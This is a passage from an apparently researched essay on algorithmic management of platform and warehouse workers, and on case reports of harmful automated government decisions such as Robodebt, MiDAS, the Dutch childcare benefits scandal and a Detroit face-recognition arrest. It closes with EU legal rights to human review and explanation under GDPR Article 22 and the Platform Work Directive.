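Ratings allow one job to affect the next. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, which combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients with their record of meeting budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to projects. Under such a system, a freelancer might agree to a client's unreasonable request because she could lose next month's work over a bad review.

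A freelancer may not know that a rating has hurt her. As Qinlei Wang (2026) explains in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, her calendar can empty because demand has fallen, clients want something else, her profile has changed or the platform has intervened. The platform's records could help distinguish these causes, but she sees only the empty calendar. She can still cut her price, rewrite her profile or complain, but she has to guess which would help.

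### Targets and games in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse workers usually know more about what the software measures, though they often have to find out for themselves. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports two years of research on workers in Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon read three online forums where workers discuss the job, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. None was a manager, and most were in their twenties. She didn't observe work inside the warehouses, so the study relies on what workers wrote and told her.

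Workers scan almost everything they handle, and the system uses the time between scans to calculate how many items they process per hour. According to the forums, a new worker fetching items from shelves had to fetch over 200 an hour. In peak seasons the expected rate was 420, or one item about every nine seconds. One interviewee said breaks counted against the rate, so at 200 an hour a fifteen-minute break would leave 50 items to make up. The same worker said managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless they accepted an excuse.

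The system also directs the order and method of work. One worker said that pickers who followed its instructions had to make the same trips back and forth. Workers therefore invented what they called tricks. Some fetched quick items such as chocolate bars first, which gave them time for bulky ones later. Others covered for a neighbour who had stepped away, so that the system wouldn't record the neighbour as idle.

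Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks as *work games*, an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who became so absorbed in beating his quota while working in a factory that he willingly produced more for the company. The warehouse games give workers some control over how they do the job, but winning usually means hitting Amazon's target, so Cheon and Erickson see most of the tricks as a mixture of resistance and consent.

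This is convincing for the chocolate bars but less so for toilet breaks, which Cheon and Erickson also treat as a small game that workers win if they return before the system marks them as off task. Workers who hurry back may simply be afraid of a warning.

The forums probably attracted people with more interest in tricks, or more complaints, than the average worker. Many others refused to be interviewed, often because they had signed a confidentiality agreement or had no energy left to talk. So the study can't show what share of workers play these games. But interviewees from many warehouses gave similar accounts of how scanning produces a rate, so they were probably not describing one unusually strict site.

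### Pay and penalties in India

For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 gig workers who drove passengers, made deliveries or provided services in people's homes. They held these interviews in and around Delhi and in Bengaluru, mostly in person. They also spoke to 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates.

Some workers had gained a lot from the apps. An unemployed electrician had approached potential customers and handed out visiting cards without success, but after joining a platform he could support his family and pay off his debts. Business leaders said new workers could sign up and start earning within hours, which used to take days. One driver complained that the platform also gave work to people from outside the area, who presumably benefited.

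These gains are in a broader kind of autonomy than work autonomy. The electrician has more control over his life because he has an income, even if the app closely controls each job. But many workers had joined because they lacked other options, which puts them in a weak position to reject bad terms.

Pay was a common complaint. Interviewees said that platforms could change rates without notice and that workers struggled to understand why their earnings varied. One interviewee argued that competition keeps platforms fairly open, because many workers use several apps and will leave one that doesn't pay fairly or clearly. But this requires workers to compare pay across apps, which is hard when it depends on changing bonuses, ratings and demand.

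Penalties were even harder to anticipate. One worker submitted a selfie in his company T-shirt, and the platform penalised him for not wearing it. Drivers said they got no leeway for heavy traffic. Another interviewee described a platform fining a food courier 3,200 rupees, possibly a large part of a week's income, after a single customer complaint. Kumar and Narayanan cite a separate survey in which 68% of cab drivers in selected cities had faced unexplained deductions.

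Workers often had nobody to ask about a penalty. They found chat support useful for urgent problems during a job, such as cancelling an order, but much less useful for disputes over pay or deactivation. Platforms had sharply reduced their local staff after the pandemic and relied increasingly on chatbots. One worker said the chatbot on his old platform didn't understand his problems. Workers wanted to speak to a person and get an answer by a deadline.

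An unexplained penalty is mainly a loss of standing, but it can also reduce work autonomy. If a courier doesn't know whether he lost money because of his route, a refused order or an angry customer, he may become cautious about all three and give up choices the platform never meant to forbid.

Many of the workers thought that people, such as a supervisor or "a team in Bangalore", were making these decisions. They were partly right, although Kumar and Narayanan treat this belief as a misunderstanding of automated management. Software may calculate each payment, but people at the company choose the rates and can change them.

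### Choosing the hours but not the terms

Many people take up gig work because they can choose when to work. The *autonomy paradox* is that they set their own hours, but the system shapes the consequences of each choice. A study by Cameron (2024), summarised in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, found that ride-hailing platforms secure drivers' consent through "constant, confined choices". Drivers felt skilled and in control both when they followed the app's suggestions and when they tried to game it, but either way they mostly served the platform's aims.

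An invented example shows how a bonus can do this. A delivery app pays $5 per order, and a courier usually completes two orders an hour, so she earns $10 an hour. The app adds $60 if she completes 50 orders by midnight on Sunday. At six o'clock on Sunday evening she has done 44 and would like to go home. If she stays, she might earn:

| After six o'clock | Hours worked | Extra earnings | Earnings per hour |
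|---|---|---|---|
| Six orders at the usual speed | 3 | $90 | $30.00 |
| Six orders at half the usual speed | 6 | $90 | $15.00 |
| Only five orders by midnight | 6 | $25 | $4.17 |

Going home three hours early would cost her $30 without the bonus and $90 with it, so she will probably stay, although nobody has told her to. If orders then slow to half the usual speed, she still has good reason to continue, and the platform has a courier available for six hours instead of three at no extra cost. If she falls one order short, she will have worked the whole evening for less than half her normal rate.

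Some Indian workers suspect that platforms deliberately send them orders more slowly as they approach a bonus. Kumar and Narayanan heard this in interviews with executives, business leaders and advocates, and report it as something workers perceive, without testing it. Orders could also slow down without any intent by the platform. If hundreds of couriers have the same Sunday deadline, many will be working at once to complete the last few orders they need, so each will get fewer. A platform could check by comparing couriers just short of the threshold with others working in the same area at the same time, but couriers can't make this comparison because they see only the orders on their own phones.

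Not every bonus reduces autonomy. Higher pay on Sundays also makes it more expensive to stay at home, and most people would welcome it. If the courier knows the terms in advance and the bonus does not lower her basic pay, she has gained an option. Her complaint is much stronger if the platform can change the terms, or the flow of orders, after she has done 44 deliveries. According to the republican argument, she has some reason to object even if the platform never slows her orders, because it could do so without her knowing.

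### How platforms respond to workarounds and strikes

Couriers who dislike a platform's terms can try to get around them alone or protest together. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described how their companies notice unusual behaviour, decide what it means and respond.

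Some couriers acted alone, for example by misreporting their location or using more than one account. Others repeatedly turned down orders, hoping the system would raise the fee. Managers had trouble spotting these tactics among huge numbers of deliveries, and sometimes noticed only when a whole city's couriers were using the same one. They then had to decide whether the tactic was harmless gaming, fraud or a protest. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 nobody cared much about fraud because the business was growing.

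When a platform does object to a workaround, it usually changes the system for everyone. One platform capped the fee at £45 per order so that couriers couldn't keep raising it by refusing orders. Another common response was to check couriers' identity or location more often. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers can end up strengthening the system that controls them. Workers who exploit a gap reveal it to the company, in effect doing unpaid software testing. The company then closes the gap with a new rule that also applies to couriers who never exploited it.

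The harm to honest couriers will vary from rule to rule. A £45 limit probably makes no difference to most deliveries. One manager said that a two-digit code, which customers give on delivery, cut the share of orders falsely marked as delivered from about 2% to about 0.2%. The code takes time on every delivery, but it could protect an honest courier from a customer who falsely claims the food never came. Repeated face scans offer the courier less in return, particularly if the software makes mistakes like the one about the T-shirt.

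Strikes work differently because they are public, and a courier who logs off with hundreds of others wants the company to notice. Managers said platforms sometimes negotiated, and some had become more willing to talk to unions. But platforms have also learned to limit the damage. When too few couriers are working, software can show customers fewer restaurants so that fewer orders arrive late. One manager said a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the company about 13,000, which the manager called "peanuts", and that the real risk was to its reputation.

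Kumar and Narayanan saw a more successful strike during their fieldwork in Delhi. Grocery couriers stopped accepting orders because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some couriers whose pay hadn't changed joined in, and the company raised pay. One success doesn't prove that strikes usually work, but it fits Dasgupta and colleagues' suggestion that open protest may win concessions, while secret workarounds more often lead to tighter controls.

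*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* criticises earlier research for assuming that all workers can use the same tactics, when their motives and resources differ. A courier who owes rent on Friday may be unable to join a strike, and may also lose the most from a new limit on fees.

The managers' accounts call for some caution. Dasgupta and colleagues contacted 89 people, mostly through LinkedIn, and found some of the 17 participants through personal contacts, so the managers may have been unusually open or proud of their work. The managers also had reason to present new controls as a response to cheating. A platform might have introduced face scans even if every courier had followed the rules, and these interviews can't show whether it would have.

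### Losing a bad supervisor

Software can also give workers more freedom if it replaces a manager who has favourites or changes the rules from day to day. The warehouse study gives this idea some support, because Amazon's workers had to deal with managers as well as the software. When the system recorded idle time, a worker had to explain it to a manager, who could accept the explanation or issue a warning. One worker got the record corrected after an hour of work appeared as a break, and thought it helped to be on good terms with management. Others said some managers used the tracking to harass people about their speed.

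Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers were the only source of unpredictability for these workers. A worker whose manager disliked her might well prefer a fixed rule that applied to everyone, because she would know what she had to do and wouldn't have to try to please the manager. Cheon and Erickson cite earlier research in which removing the human manager gave workers a sense of autonomy, though it also risked making them more dependent on the platform.

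But the manager who can treat her unfairly can also correct the record when a conveyor breaks down. *Algorithmic Management*, an article published by the Weizenbaum Institute, describes a scale by Alex Wood that helps explain this trade-off. Under "conditional" algorithmic management, human managers intervene when the system prompts them, while under "high" algorithmic management the system runs automatically. The warehouses are closer to the first, and Amazon's workers complained that managers had too much discretion. Many delivery apps are closer to the second, and couriers in India complained that they couldn't reach anyone who had discretion over their case.

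Removing the supervisor doesn't necessarily remove bias. On many platforms, customers' ratings replace a manager's opinion. Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers discriminate too, and may be harder to hold accountable than managers. They also noted in 2020 that research on bias in algorithmic recommendations lacked the comparisons needed to show whether the new processes were better or worse than the old ones. Interviews alone can't provide those comparisons, because a worker can describe how a bad manager treated her without knowing how the software would have treated her.

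An employer could get some of the benefit and still keep the person who corrects mistakes. Amazon's managers, for example, could still excuse idle time but would have to record a reason. A worker could ask someone else to review a refusal. That would make favouritism harder, and a worker who had spent twenty minutes beside a broken conveyor wouldn't need to be on good terms with her manager to get the record changed.

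## Case reports of automated decisions that harmed people

Inquiries, audits and court judgments are some of the best evidence of how an automated decision went wrong and who knew about it, because official investigators can sometimes read internal records that the people affected can't. A courier, for example, can describe how an app treated her, but she can't read the emails in which the company decided how the app should work. The Australian government handed over 958,000 documents to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that also heard 115 witnesses, according to the commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

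### Robodebt in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

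Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefits for the next 13. She has earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but now seems to have hidden A$13,000. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

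| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850. Averaging also understates what she earned while working, but she wasn't claiming benefits then, so that mistake doesn't reduce the debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

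Before Robodebt, officials usually looked into such a discrepancy themselves, for instance by asking an employer for pay records, but the scheme required the person to explain it. It went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were at least five years old. If people couldn't explain the discrepancy, the department decided that they owed the money and could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

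People made the decisive mistake before the software sent any letters. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely said that how the department assessed income wouldn't change.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's summary of the inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it continued. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions. The government didn't appeal against them either, though an appeal might have produced a ruling that applied to everyone. A person who won therefore cleared only their own debt, and the department kept sending the same letter to others.

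The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and announced refunds the following year. A first settlement paid about A$112 million. Documents from the Royal Commission then supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Some of the money is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

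In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. But taxpayers are paying the compensation, and because the government settled, no trial tested what each official knew.

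### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency told people that they owed money, as Robodebt did, and also accused them of fraud. Its $47 million system, MiDAS, began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013 and also searched six years of old claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' allegations about how the software worked. It looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records, and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it recorded fraud. Someone who had found a job in 2010 had little reason to check an unemployment account in 2014, so she might first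 learn of the accusation when the state took her tax refund. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency made 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The agency later reviewed them all and, by its own count, reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved a person, or about 70% overall. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of some 22,000 computer-only findings.

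Decisions with human involvement had a far lower error rate, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of fraud. A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still have been paid incorrectly, since fraud requires intent and people can fill in a form wrongly by accident.

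The agency finished its review in August 2017 and refunded $20.8 million. Compensation took much longer because the state fought the claim until it lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022. It then agreed to pay another $20 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that a judge gave final approval fifteen months later, for about 3,200 people, roughly one in sixteen of those accused. The number was this small partly because the settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022).

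### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. Most of the financial ruin came from how officials and judges applied the law, though the algorithm that people often blame for the scandal also did real harm.

The benefit covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays €8,000, and the parents can prove that they paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, they would be entitled to 80% of €9,500, or €7,600, and would repay €400. In such cases, the tax authority demanded the full €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also refused affordable repayment plans to many parents it had labelled deliberately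 or grossly negligent, often on weak evidence.

From 2013, a *risk classification model* scored applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that officials who received a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score. They had to look for something wrong without knowing why the application had scored highly, which must have made a missing receipt look more suspicious than it was.

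We can separate the two causes by imagining the case without each one. Without the model, officials would still have ruined families through their own fraud investigations. In one, which began with suspicions about a childminding agency, they stopped payments to hundreds of parents, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment of 232 families. Officials also used nationality in their own searches for fraud. Without the all-or-nothing rule, the model would still have singled out foreigners for checks and delays, which is a serious wrong, but a parent with a missing receipt would have owed hundreds of euros instead of thousands.

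A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. Wronged parents became entitled to at least €30,000, and the authorities were still processing claims in 2025. The Data Protection Authority, itself a state body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

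### A face recognition match in Detroit

A face recognition search returns the faces in a database that look most similar to the one in a photograph. It can return a close match even if the culprit isn't in the database. Police policies therefore tend to treat a match as a lead that officers must check. One such policy, from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), states that face recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause, the standard that American police must meet to arrest someone.

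Porcha Woodruff's arrest shows how a lead can become an identification without anyone openly breaking such a rule. The facts come from *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that he had been carjacked after spending time with a woman he didn't know. Detective LaShauntia Oliver found video of a woman returning his phone to a petrol station and asked for a search, which produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it, but she was still officially a lead at that point.

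The next day, police put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked it out. This did not independently confirm the software's match, because the software had searched for a face like the one in the video. If the woman in the video was the culprit, Woodruff was bound to look like the culprit. A witness who then picks the closest likeness from a line-up is repeating the software's comparison. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, similarly argued to the court that a witness identification based only on a face match is inherently suggestive.

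On paper, however, police now had an eyewitness. A captain approved the warrant request, a prosecutor authorised the warrant, and a magistrate signed it. Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the video. Oliver realised they had the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff.

Correcting the mistake still took nineteen days. Oliver told her superior, but Woodruff stayed in custody because the warrant was valid. Oliver couldn't reach the prosecutors. She told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff had contractions in detention and went to hospital after her release that evening. Police kept Woodruff's phone overnight because Oliver wanted the records to "clear her even more", and then applied to search them without mentioning the pregnancy. A court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

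In August 2025, the judge ruled in the detective's favour. The city had already left the case by agreement, so the court held nobody liable. American law often protects officers who make an honest mistake, whether or not they used software. In *Angelo Jackson v. Michael Carin* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit sympathised with a man jailed after a mistaken identification but also ruled for the detective in his case.

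More recent cases suggest that the problem has continued. In Kentucky, a detective allegedly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud based only on a face recognition match, although the detective's department allowed matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, reasoning that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The two lawsuits were at different stages, so they aren't directly comparable. But together they hint that officers have an incentive to arrange line-ups that add almost no new information, because doing so may still protect them. Detroit has since banned line-ups based only on a face match.

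In Florida, Robert Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police had independent evidence but left it out of the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the application didn't mention that the image was poor, that number-plate records showed no sign of his vehicles in the county, or that he lived in Fort Myers. The suspect was supposedly a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. A court has yet to test these claims. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another man arrested in Jacksonville, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by court order.

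### What the cases have in common

In each case, the accused had to disprove a claim that nobody had properly checked. Automation makes this more likely because it makes accusing people easier without making it easier for them to defend themselves. An official who must collect payslips before claiming a debt can pursue only a few people a week. If software sends the letters, the agency can pursue thousands, and each of them still has to spend days looking for old payslips. Some will give up or never see the letter, and the agency can then treat their silence as proof of a debt or even of fraud.

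Woodruff's case involved one search and one arrest, so scale matters less. Several officials relied on the same weak evidence, each perhaps assuming that someone else had tested it. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), commenting on the jailing of a Tennessee woman in North Dakota, describes approvals like these as "one judgment, repeated three times". Unlike the hurried reviewers in the field studies, an official can read a file carefully and still miss the mistake if everything in the file comes from the same source.

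The cases differ more in why people couldn't get a good reason for the decisions. A Dutch official couldn't explain a risk score because the system didn't show what had produced it. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, but the government had no lawful basis for using it. Requiring agencies to explain their software would have helped the Dutch parents, but it would have helped people in Australia only if someone had acted on the explanation.

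Appeals were weak for a similar reason. Australians could win at a tribunal without changing the rule that had produced their debt. Dutch parents went to court, but the judges agreed with the tax authority. In Detroit, the detective knew the truth but couldn't release Woodruff, and the people who could were hard to reach. An appeal needs someone who has both the facts and the power to act on them, and that person must also be able to change the system to prevent further mistakes.

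### Are these cases typical?

Inquiries and lawsuits focus on the worst failures, so four scandals can't show that automated decisions usually go wrong, or that they go wrong more often than human ones. Counts of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition have the same limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* mentions over a dozen. These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many innocent people pleaded guilty.

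Human-run systems also fail badly. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the wrongful convictions that the Innocence Project, an American legal charity, has helped overturn with DNA evidence. The Dutch tax authority ruined families it had selected without a model. Michigan had good reason to want a better system before MiDAS, because auditors had found that the unemployment office's mistakes and failure to catch fraud had cost about $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011).

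But the old office and the new system made opposite mistakes. The auditors complained that the office overpaid people, which costs every taxpayer a little, while MiDAS accused innocent people of fraud, which could cost a household its savings. Comparing them only by the number of mistakes or the total dollars would hide this difference.

Some conclusions don't need a comparison. Anyone can work out that averaging gives the woman in the example a debt she doesn't owe, and the debt would be just as false if a clerk had calculated it by hand. A single case can also refute a general assurance. After Woodruff's arrest, a police force can't reasonably claim that requiring a witness, a prosecutor and a magistrate guarantees that a match will remain only a lead. Defenders of a new system can still argue that it differs from these four, but they should be able to point to the difference, such as an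 official who checks the evidence before the accusation goes out.

Unlike in most scandals, the agency that used MiDAS reviewed all its fraud findings from the period, not just those that people had complained about, so the error rates aren't distorted by which victims found a lawyer. The rates describe one badly designed system and are little evidence about automation in general, but they show that the agency could have discovered the problem much sooner. If 85% of computer-only findings were wrong, staff who checked twenty at random in the first week would have expected to find about seventeen mistakes.

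## Legal rights to information, human review and appeal

Many people in those scandals had some way to appeal, but they often didn't know what they were appealing against. European Union law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is meant to give people both an explanation and a human to complain to.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

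Article 22 has wide exceptions, as its full text, reprinted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), shows. A firm may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then at least let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, for instance to detect fraud and tax evasion, if it includes suitable safeguards. In practice, Article 22 may therefore give someone human review only after the automated decision. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

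*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that European regulators count human involvement only if it is meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, an employer could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" on every dismissal.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the EU AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026, so that amendment's passage doesn't mean Article 22 has changed. Anyone relying on the exact wording of Article 22 should check the current version.

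### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

If the matter ended there, OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

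The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if clients such as banks give the score a determining role. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling did not ban credit scores, because the Court left the German court to decide whether national law validly allowed such scoring.

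The same reasoning should apply to hiring. Suppose a company sells employers a score for each video interview, and one employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60. Although a recruiter sends the rejections, the score probably determines the outcome. If the recruiter regularly invites low scorers to a second interview, the score probably doesn't determine the outcome.

The ruling is hard to apply to cases that fall between these two. A recruiter who agrees with the score 80% of the time may be following it or may have reached the same view independently, as the bail judge in Wisconsin usually did even without seeing the score. A court would need to know what the recruiter would have decided without the score, and few employers collect that evidence.

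According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

### Uber's drivers in Amsterdam

Four drivers tested the meaning of "solely" after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's process was fairly careful on paper. The company said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then made the decision, under internal rules that required them to look beyond the software's output (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out both sides). The two employees had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, which covers an earlier stage of the dispute.

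In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four Uber account closures it reviewed were fully automated decisions. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced them, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

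The ruling makes human-washing harder because a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just point to its procedure manual, and only the company has the records. The interview is a weaker test, because a platform could ring every driver for five minutes, read out the accusation and close the account whatever the driver said. A court would learn more from figures on how often interviews change the outcome.

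In linked rulings that day, the court largely granted drivers' requests for information about how Uber and its rival Ola matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. But it read the right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that the Austrian regulator took a broader view in 2020.

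Under the narrow reading, a platform that adds a genuine reviewer may owe the driver less information than one that lets software decide alone, even if the reviewer relies heavily on the same fraud score. The driver may therefore be unable to find out what the reviewer looked at.

### What a company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the Court of Justice's ruling on what an explanation must contain. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may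 help.

The words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible explanation that had no bearing on the decision, like the one the benefits claimant received in the earlier example. But discovering that an explanation is false may require a regulator with access to the system.

### Years of waiting

These rights have worked for some people, but very slowly. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and got her ruling from the Court of Justice more than five years later. The Amsterdam drivers won in April 2023, but a court found in October that Uber still hadn't complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

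The largest case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, but no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

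Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many people the case concerns. Still, a fine based on a company's turnover can look enormous next to the number of people the company harmed, and it does not directly help them. A digital rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a separate compensation claim.

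Another lawsuit could extend Article 22 much further. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a class action against Uber in the Netherlands, argues that automated pay and ride allocation also break the rule. The claimants' economists preliminarily estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has yet tested these figures.

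A few thousand fares and ride offers make up a driver's income, though Uber could correctly reply that no single one affects the driver significantly. If courts look at only one decision at a time, Article 22 will cover the closing of a driver's account but none of the earlier decisions that determined what the driver earned.

Nearly all these cases depended on a union, a campaign group or an unusually persistent individual. This partly supports Huq's doubt that individuals acting alone will make much use of such rights, but it also suggests that organisations can use them on people's behalf.

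### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with several of these weaknesses for people who work through apps. EU governments adopted it in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the directive's duties on algorithms also protect self-employed workers.

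Under the directive, a platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data and main criteria these systems use, and on what grounds it may suspend them. It may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. At least every two years, it must assess how the systems affect workers, and it must have enough trained staff with the power to override the systems' decisions.

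Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

Workers can demand an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or *supported*. Adding a human reviewer therefore no longer reduces what the platform must explain, as it did under the Amsterdam rulings. The courier from the first section could ask why she had lost her Friday evenings, be told that her deliveries were late, and reply that the kitchen had been slow.

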